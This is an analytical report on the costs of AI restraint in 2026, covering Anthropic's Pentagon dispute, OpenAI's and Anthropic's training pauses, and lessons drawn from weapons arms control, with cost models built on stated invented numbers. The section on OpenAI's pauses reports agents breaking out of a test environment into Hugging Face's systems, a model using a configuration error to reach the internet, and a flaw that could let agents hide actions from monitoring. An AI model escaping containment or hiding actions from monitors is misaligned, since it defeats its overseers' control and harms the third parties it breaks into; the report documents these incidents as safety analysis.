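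The Pentagon took longer to replace Claude than to sign with OpenAI. In late March it was still using Claude to support the bombing of Iran, and the model was "deeply embedded" in military systems, according to a Washington Post report quoted in The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. Officials evidently valued Anthropic's technology. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* says that only days before blacklisting the company, Hegseth had proposed using emergency powers to compel it to supply that technology. The government also kept discussing the use of Anthropic's newer Mythos model for sensitive work.

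The military may have lost some capability while it switched suppliers. But Anthropic had offered to keep providing Claude for all but the two forbidden uses, so most of any loss came from the Pentagon's decision to remove Claude altogether. Nobody has shown publicly that American forces had to give up an operation or a weapon because of Anthropic's restrictions.

Anthropic warned that the designation could cost it billions of dollars in business. So far its accounts show little sign of this. CzechCrunch's *OpenAI se topí ve ztrátách, Anthropic mu byznysově utíká* (2026) reports revenue of $33 billion in the first three quarters of 2026. Even if the full $200 million had been due in that period, it would have been only about 0.6 percent of that revenue. Revenue might have grown faster if defence contractors had been free to use Claude. Patience (2026), in *Edition 15*, notes that growth had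 slowed before the company sold shares to the public in November, but he doesn't connect the slowdown with the Pentagon.

### OpenAI's two pauses

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke out of their testing environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped some of its training, and did so again in September after another escape. Anthropic announced its own delay in November.

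| Pause | What stopped | How long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks, but until 28 August for the largest run | Smaller training runs and work on products |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models | 11 days | Releases of models it had already trained |
| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of its next flagship model | At least six weeks | Smaller-scale research |

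Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well.

OpenAI had a second reason for slowing down in August. It could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had "critical" hacking abilities, and its own safety rules required stronger protection before work continued. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached that level, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. By then the company had restarted its largest training run but was still holding back some small experimental ones.

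In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training again and had teams of agents look for ways out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, after OpenAI had fixed the flaws. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause lasted 11 days.

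Both pauses were unilateral, since OpenAI did not wait for competitors to stop, but they were also partly repairs rather than concessions to rivals. A company whose software has just broken into another company has legal and commercial reasons to find out why, so OpenAI would probably have had to stop some of this work whatever it thought about racing.

### What the OpenAI pauses cost

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no total. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that outside experts estimated that investigating the Hugging Face attack used $4 million to $15 million of computing. That is at most 0.15 percent of OpenAI's revenue for the quarter.

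Monitoring may be a greater burden than the pauses in the long run, because it continues for as long as OpenAI keeps the safeguards. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models, though the figure varies widely between tasks. A competitor that didn't monitor its models could use that computing for more training or testing.

The pauses did not visibly reduce OpenAI's sales. Revenue rose by about half between the second and third quarters, to $10 billion, even though the third quarter included the summer pause and most of the September one. This is weak evidence that the pauses cost OpenAI little, because customers were paying for models it had already trained. Any loss would appear later, if a new model arrived late or was worse than a competitor's. OpenAI also raised less than half of the $30 billion it sought that autumn. CzechCrunch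 links the shortfall to OpenAI's losses and earlier slow growth. The company lost $10.9 billion in the third quarter before counting employees' share awards, so the pauses are unlikely to be the main reason for the shortfall.

Competitors kept releasing models. Nolan (2026) reports in *What AI slowdown?* that OpenAI and Anthropic released cheaper versions of their flagship models within hours of each other on 22 September, during the second pause. OpenAI could do so because it had trained its model before the pause. In October Meta released Muse Wonder, its first model to compete with the best from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Three days later it released another large model that anyone can download. Meta must have done most of the work on both before September, so an 11-day pause at OpenAI can't explain them. These releases do show how many competitors were close enough to benefit from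 a longer pause.

OpenAI's efforts led to some useful repairs. But METR and Redwood Research, which study AI safety, reported on 22 October that they had found further weaknesses in its internal systems during a review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

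### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic's delay looks more like a deliberate sacrifice. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its safety work by then. The February policy did not require the delay, and Amodei said no security incident had prompted it.

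Anthropic is using the delay to protect its models from theft and improve their alignment, or how well their behaviour matches what people intend. It has moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It has also fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that the company will now wait 14 days before using a new model to help develop later ones.

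Amodei called a six-week delay "substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and are usually six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If so, the delay would use up 12 to 23 percent of Anthropic's lead over Chinese companies, or almost half of a three-month lead over an American competitor.

The delay sets Anthropic back further because its research has sped up. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR, which examined Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, six weeks of work produces about as much improvement as twelve weeks did before. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) says that Anthropic's smaller research projects are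 continuing, and Amodei expects them to make up for some of the delay.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, adding roughly $260 billion to the company's value. The shares had been trading for less than two weeks, and a single day's price can move for many reasons, so at most the rise suggests that shareholders didn't expect the delay to do serious damage.

The United States has less to lose from the delay than Anthropic does. The national lead over China depends on whichever American company is ahead, so a pause at one company reduces that lead only if the company is the leader, and only until the next American company catches up. If all the leading American companies stopped for six weeks, the country would lose nearly six weeks of its lead.

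Amodei wants other companies to slow down too, and thinks only a law can ensure that they do. He still rejects a complete halt, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. OpenAI's leaders answered within hours by proposing flexible limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Their proposal concerns future systems and would not by itself delay the next model OpenAI trains.

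## What the weapons cases can and cannot say about AI restraint

The AI pauses of 2026 lasted weeks, and no government has yet given up an AI system that its armed forces badly wanted. Any prediction of what a state would lose through greater restraint therefore has to be based on cases involving other weapons. How reliable such a prediction is depends on the kind of restraint.

### Three kinds of AI restraint

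A state can forgo one use of AI, such as letting it decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. It can build military systems that refuse to carry out unlawful attacks, such as an unprovoked strike on another country. It can also slow or halt the development of more capable AI.

| AI restraint | Closest precedent | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| No AI authority over nuclear launch | No first use | Rivals can see even less of whether the state keeps its word |
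| Weapons that refuse unlawful attacks | No first use | Software has to recognise what counts as an attack |
| A halt to frontier development | Renouncing a capability | The state destroys nothing, and rivals keep improving the technology |

A state that bars AI from launching nuclear weapons keeps the weapons and gives up one way of using them, as China did when it pledged no first use in 1964. China stored its warheads apart from its missiles, which made its pledge somewhat more believable. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, think an adversary probably could not observe limits on AI in nuclear command. But a state has less reason to break a ban on AI launches than a no-first-use pledge, because striking first might gain it something, while letting software launch the missiles mostly adds a risk of starting a nuclear war by mistake.

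An AI weapon trained to refuse unlawful attacks could prevent some that a pledge would not, because it would still refuse if a leader broke the pledge in a crisis. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses "active shields", weapons that can fire only in response to aggression. But unless engineers build the limit into hardware, a government could remove it almost as easily as it could drop a pledge, because anyone who holds an AI model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can undo its training to refuse with little effort.

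The software must also judge what is happening. Indian strategists still argue about whether a Pakistani missile being readied for launch would count as an attack, and the designers of a weapon that can refuse to fire would have to settle such questions in advance. The weapon would also need accurate information. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, describes a Tomahawk missile that destroyed a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026. According to an investigation it cites, the Pentagon's Maven system had probably used old data that still listed the school as a military site. A weapon trained to refuse unlawful attacks would still have fired if given the same data.

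Halting AI development resembles Nixon's decision to stop making biological weapons, except that a halted developer keeps its models, chips and engineers. It also gives up more than a weapon, since the same research might have produced medicines and revenue. Another difference is that rivals learn from the leader and will learn less once it stops, which reduces the disadvantage of halting. This was also true to some extent in the biological case, where Soviet scientists followed lines of research they had seen in the American program. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) includes this effect in an economic model of two countries racing to develop AI.

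### The case that restraint is usually cheap

Most of the states in the weapons cases lost little. South Africa probably gained by disarming, and the United States suffered no known defeat or political setback from giving up biological weapons.

Optimists can add dozens of less famous examples, which Matthijs Maas collected in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). States abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs they started or considered. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive dust. Edward Teller designed a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. Many people at the time thought some of these technologies were inevitable.

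Maas argues that we underestimate how often states decide not to build a weapon, because an unbuilt weapon leaves little trace. When we do notice one, we tend to assume that the government gave it up because it knew the weapon would never work. Sometimes the reason was a treaty, public pressure or fear of the consequences. This is the best reply to the objection that states give up only useless weapons, since some of those weapons may look useless only because nobody built them.

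But motives are hard to establish, and some of his examples are weak. He attributes the decline of early electric cars to buyers who found petrol cars more masculine, though poor batteries must have mattered too. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a stricter test. It looks for cases where someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of harm to others. Nixon's decision would probably fail this test, because his advisers expected little from the weapons. South Africa's would fail too, since its government thought the bombs had become a burden.

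Maas doesn't expect restraint in AI to be easy. In his cases, restraint was easier when the technology took a long time to develop and made no money in the meantime, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. AI companies sell every model they finish, and several compete. Public dislike is the most likely of these conditions to appear. Ferguson (2026) notes growing public disquiet about AI, and AI Impacts' *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* finds that social attitudes strongly influence whether anyone pursues a technology.

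### The case that AI is too general and too decisive

Lamberth and Scharre compare AI to electricity. Armies will use it for logistics, maintenance and intelligence as well as weapons, so asking them to give it up would be like asking nineteenth-century governments to agree to "No industrialization". A state that gave up all military AI would fall behind in nearly everything its army does, and no state in the weapons cases took a comparable risk.

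AI might also be decisive in a way that mines and anthrax were not. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, notes that some nuclear agreements worked partly because both sides accepted that they were equally vulnerable. If winning an AI race could bring a lasting monopoly, the leader would have no such reason to hold back. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause on 8 September 2026, in a remark quoted by the Center for American Progress: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Anthropic has argued that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid making it easier for China's government to catch up.

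AI's generality is a strong argument against banning military AI but a weak one against narrower limits, because a state that keeps AI out of nuclear launch decisions can still use it for everything else. Governments have limited particular uses of general technologies before, with mixed results. Lamberth and Scharre attribute the failure of such limits in the early twentieth century mainly to the way the weapons worked in war. For example, the rules required a submarine to surface and take a merchant crew aboard before sinking their ship, which exposed the submarine to attack by even a lightly armed merchant ship.

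The argument from decisiveness applies mainly to a halt in development. Patell and Guest doubt that AI will let any country impose its will permanently, because that country would first have to reduce nuclear retaliation to a level it could bear. They are more worried that a rival will believe this is about to happen and attack while it still can. In that case, the more decisive AI looks, the more the leading country gains by convincing others that it won't threaten their survival. Patell and Guest defend such reassurance against people who regard it as a concession to an adversary. They say its purpose is to spare the United States a war that would do the country great harm even if it won.

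This is a good reason for a leading country to promise restraint in how it uses powerful AI, but a weaker reason to stop developing it, because a country that stops may soon lose its lead. Even a small chance of a permanent Chinese or American monopoly would outweigh most of the other harms and benefits, and we can't estimate that chance from the history of weapons.

### The case that states gave up what they did not need

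States have kept nuclear weapons and mostly given up chemical ones, although nuclear weapons are far more terrible. Lamberth and Scharre say this is because nuclear weapons are more useful, and conclude that arms control succeeds most often for weapons "that are not especially valuable". One of their examples is the German army's decision to withdraw its sawback bayonet during the First World War, which can't have weakened the army much. They also cite the political scientist James Morrow, who studied violations of the laws of war in 48 wars and concluded that "Unilateral restraint is rare."

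Morrow studied armies that were already fighting, whereas nearly all the weapons renunciations in this report took place in peacetime. Still, the objection is serious enough that it would be a mistake to use the average losses from past renunciations to predict the losses from AI restraint.

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth 2022) calls it "oversimplified" to say that states can ban only useless weapons. States have sometimes accepted limits to make war less horrible, as the paper notes, but most of the bans it counts as successes concern weapons that were not very effective.

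Despite this objection, the history is still useful if we apply it more carefully. If states lost little by renouncing weapons because the weapons had certain features, we can ask whether a proposed AI restraint has the same features. The weapons cases suggest five conditions, although a dozen cases can't prove that these are the right ones.

| Condition | No AI launch authority | Refusing weapons | One-year halt |
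|---|---|---|---|
| A good substitute | Yes | Mostly | Partly |
| Small advantage to a cheating rival | Yes | Probably | Disputed |
| A gap that grows slowly | Yes | Probably | Probably not |
| Detectable cheating | No | No | Partly |
| Affordable reversal | Yes | Yes | The work restarts easily, but a lost lead may not return |

### Substitutes

The United States could give up its biological weapons because it had nuclear and chemical ones. The law professor Rebecca Crootof, whose research Scharre and Lamberth summarise, likewise finds that a weapon is hard to ban if it is the only way to achieve some goal.

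Human crews on missile submarines are a very good substitute for automated nuclear launch. A state whose AI refuses unlawful attacks can still defend itself with that AI, and its soldiers can use older weapons for anything the AI refuses. A country that halts development still has its existing models and can get more out of them. Daley notes that reasoning models can gain new abilities from extra computing while they run, without more training. But there may be no substitute if only a more capable model could do the task.

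In a war that machines are fighting, people would be too slow to take over missile defence, but a weapon that refuses some orders would still be free to shoot down incoming missiles. Human slowness hardly matters when planning an unprovoked attack, which takes weeks. Submarine crews can also wait, because an enemy is unlikely to find them. Replacing machines with people will become harder if armies retire their older weapons and train fewer people to fight without AI.

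### What a cheating rival would gain

A rival that automated its nuclear launches would be a little more certain of being able to retaliate, but it would itself bear most of the added risk of an accident. A rival whose AI weapons would attack first would have the advantage of surprise, but countries could launch surprise attacks long before AI, and it would still face an opponent that used AI freely in its own defence.

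The advantage of continuing frontier development while the other side stops is much harder to judge. In one of Gan's scenarios, both countries agree to pause for three years, but the one that is behind secretly continues and temporarily overtakes the leader's frozen models. The leader resumes work on schedule and still reaches the final level of capability first, in the fortieth month, because Gan assumes its research is several times faster than its rival's.

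A temporary lead might be enough, however, if the rival used it to break into the other country's military networks or sabotage its data centres. If that country had nuclear weapons, the rival would have to be very confident that the attack would prevent retaliation. That should discourage most governments, but it doesn't protect a country without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally.

### How fast the gap grows

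A mine made in 1990 works about as well as one made in 2028, so Finland did not fall further behind Russia with each year it went without them. AI models, however, improve every few months. If American companies are usually six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, as Amodei estimates, a one-year halt would seem to use up the whole lead.

Gan shows why the lead might last longer. Suppose the follower closes a fixed share d of the remaining gap each month by copying the leader, and gains a fixed amount from its own research. Let u be the ratio of copying to its own research at the moment the leader stops. The follower then catches up in

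ln(1 + u) ÷ d months

As the gap closes, less is left to copy, so the follower slows down. The catch-up time is (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u times the original lead. If copying supplies about 80 percent of the follower's progress, u is about 3.9 and the multiple is 2, so a follower that starts six months behind takes 12 months to catch up. If it copies nothing, it takes six months.

Gan took both the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time from forecasts by the AI Futures Project, not from measurements, and calculated how much copying would make them consistent. The result also depends on computing power. If the follower had as much as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months. The AI Futures Project's own *AI 2040* proposes that the American and Chinese governments jointly delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

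AI that speeds up AI research could make the gap grow faster still. In Gan's scenario, the last stage of development takes 18 months at full speed, and half of the progress comes in the final three months. A halt in those three months would be far more dangerous than one a year earlier. A government could reduce that danger by halting early, while everyone is moving slowly, but it would need to know roughly how far along it was, and nobody knows that now.

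### Detecting cheating

A state that holds back alone still needs to know how far its rival has got, even though the rival has promised nothing and so can't strictly cheat. The biological weapons case is discouraging because the United States had no good evidence of the Soviet program for seventeen years after both countries signed the convention.

Large AI training runs are easier to detect because, as Daley notes, they need thousands of advanced chips, a lot of electricity and a building to hold them. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor foreign computing power without the other country's help. More exact monitoring would require access to data centres, which would reveal commercial and military secrets. Better algorithms also let a developer do more with the same chips, so any limit on computing gradually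 becomes outdated.

Daley's strongest objection is that inspectors may discover a forbidden model only after the rival has trained and copied it, too late to serve as a warning. A partial answer is that even unreliable monitoring can deter cheating. In Gan's example, again with invented values, successful cheating is worth 3.2 to a country, cooperation 2.5 and an open race 1.0. Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of getting caught in time reaches 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about 32 percent.

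This answer has two weaknesses. A country that cheated anyway would succeed about 68 percent of the time. And the threat that the victim would start racing again deters cheating only if both countries have agreed to pause, because a rival that never agreed has no cooperation to lose. A state that halts alone can use monitoring only to decide when to restart.

Restrictions on software are much harder to check. Lamberth and Scharre warn that a government could change the code after inspectors leave. But verification may be no more essential for commitments on launch authority or refusing weapons than it was for Nixon's decision. A state with missile submarines would not need to know whether a person or a program had launched an attack. Wan and colleagues found that nearly 40 percent of 128 arms control agreements since 1817 had no oversight at all, so governments have often accepted limits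 they could not check.

### Going back

AI developers can restart quickly. OpenAI resumed training 11 days after its September pause began, whereas Finland will need about three years to get new land mines. Chips that a country installs during a halt also let it develop AI faster afterwards.

The objection is that a country that resumes its research may not recover its position if the rival has overtaken it and is improving faster. The country could reduce this danger by announcing in advance that it would resume if the rival came within, say, three months of catching up. It would then need good intelligence on the rival's progress, and the halt might last only a few weeks.

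Easy reversal also makes restraint less reassuring. Patell and Guest describe two reasons rivals might doubt a promise about powerful AI. A country that is careful today may behave differently once AI has made it much stronger, and its next government may have different aims. The costly gestures in Kydd's model would not reassure rivals if the prize were lasting domination, because a hostile state would make almost any sacrifice in advance to avoid being attacked before it was ready. Patell and Guest therefore think that money already spent proves little, and that the penalty for breaking the promise later must be larger than the gain.

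One of their suggestions is for the United States to keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If the United States broke its word, the host country could seize or destroy them. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a related idea from Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027*'s lead author, for an agreement between the United States and China. If the agreement collapsed, each country could use kill switches or attack data centres in third countries to destroy the computing power the other had added since the agreement began. That would return both roughly to where they started. A country acting alone can't arrange this, because its rival would have no reason to put its own new chips at risk.

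Restraint could also proceed in small steps. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests adapting Osgood's GRIT to AI. Small steps would limit the loss if the rival ignored them, but they take time to work. A rival AI program might catch up and overtake in a period as long as Gorbachev's 19-month test moratorium.

### A state whose weapons refuse to attack first

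Suppose a country builds military AI that defends it freely but refuses unlawful first attacks. The numbers in this example are invented. Over ten years, the country faces a 5 percent chance (p) of a major attack, which would cause a loss of 100 units (L1) if its AI had no such limit. Designing and testing the limit costs 0.1 units, so the saving S is −0.1. The net cost is again q × L0 − p × L1 − S.

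| Invented assumption | q | L0 | L1 | Net cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rival ignores the limit | 5% | 101 | 100 | 0.15 |
| The rival believes in it and is less afraid | 4% | 101 | 100 | −0.86 |
| The rival can trick the weapons into holding fire | 6% | 130 | 100 | 2.9 |
| Attacking first would have halved the damage | 4% | 101 | 50 | 1.64 |

In the top row, the weapons occasionally delay when they shouldn't, which raises the damage by 1 percent and brings the country no benefit. If the limit calms the rival enough to lower the chance of an attack from 5 to 4 percent, the country is better off, and would still be better off if the delays raised the damage by as much as 22 percent.

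The answer changes if the rival learns how to make an attack look harmless to the software. Patell and Guest identify this as one of the main problems with active shields, and current AI systems are vulnerable to such tricks. A rival that knew one would be more tempted to attack and would do more damage. A country could protect itself by letting human officers override a refusal once they saw that an attack had begun. But the officers could also use the override to start a war, so the rival would have less reason to feel reassured.

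The last row represents a country that could have destroyed much of its enemy's force by attacking first. Accepting the limit reassures the rival but gives up a large military advantage. India's experience suggests that few nuclear states are in this position, though better AI surveillance of enemy missiles might change that.

### A state that halts for a year

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a country with a six-month lead halts frontier development for a year while it works on safety. Without the halt, it would have faced a 5 percent chance (p) of a disastrous conflict with its rival, and a loss of 100 (L1) if that conflict occurred. The halt costs it 1 unit of income, so S is −1.

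Biological weapons in storage posed little danger to the United States, but a country developing powerful AI may lose control of it. The formula for AI therefore needs another term, A, for the expected loss from AI accidents that the halt avoids. The net cost is then q × L0 − p × L1 − S − A.

| Invented assumption | q | L0 | A | Net cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rival draws level, and the halt prevents no accidents | 6% | 100 | 0 | 2 |
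| The rival draws level, and the halt makes AI safer | 6% | 100 | 3 | −1 |
| The rival draws level, but its own AI remains dangerous | 6% | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| The rival overtakes, and the halt makes AI safer | 8% | 120 | 3 | 2.6 |

An A of 3 means that the halt lowers the chance of an accident by one percentage point and that the accident would be three times as bad as the conflict. The halt is then worthwhile if the rival only catches up, but not if the rival has plenty of computing power, catches up in a few months and pulls ahead for the rest of the year.

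The halt is also not worthwhile if most of the danger comes from the rival. An accident with either American or Chinese AI could harm people in both countries, so a country that makes only its own AI safer may remove only part of its risk. In one version of Gan's scenario, a one-year halt by the leader alone reduces the chance of a global catastrophe from 80 percent to 29 percent, almost as much as a joint pause would. These high figures come from assumptions about the risk, and the reduction also assumes that the first country to complete the most capable AI ends the danger from both programs. If each program instead stays dangerous until it is finished, even a joint two-year pause leaves a 79 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 7 percent under the more hopeful assumption.
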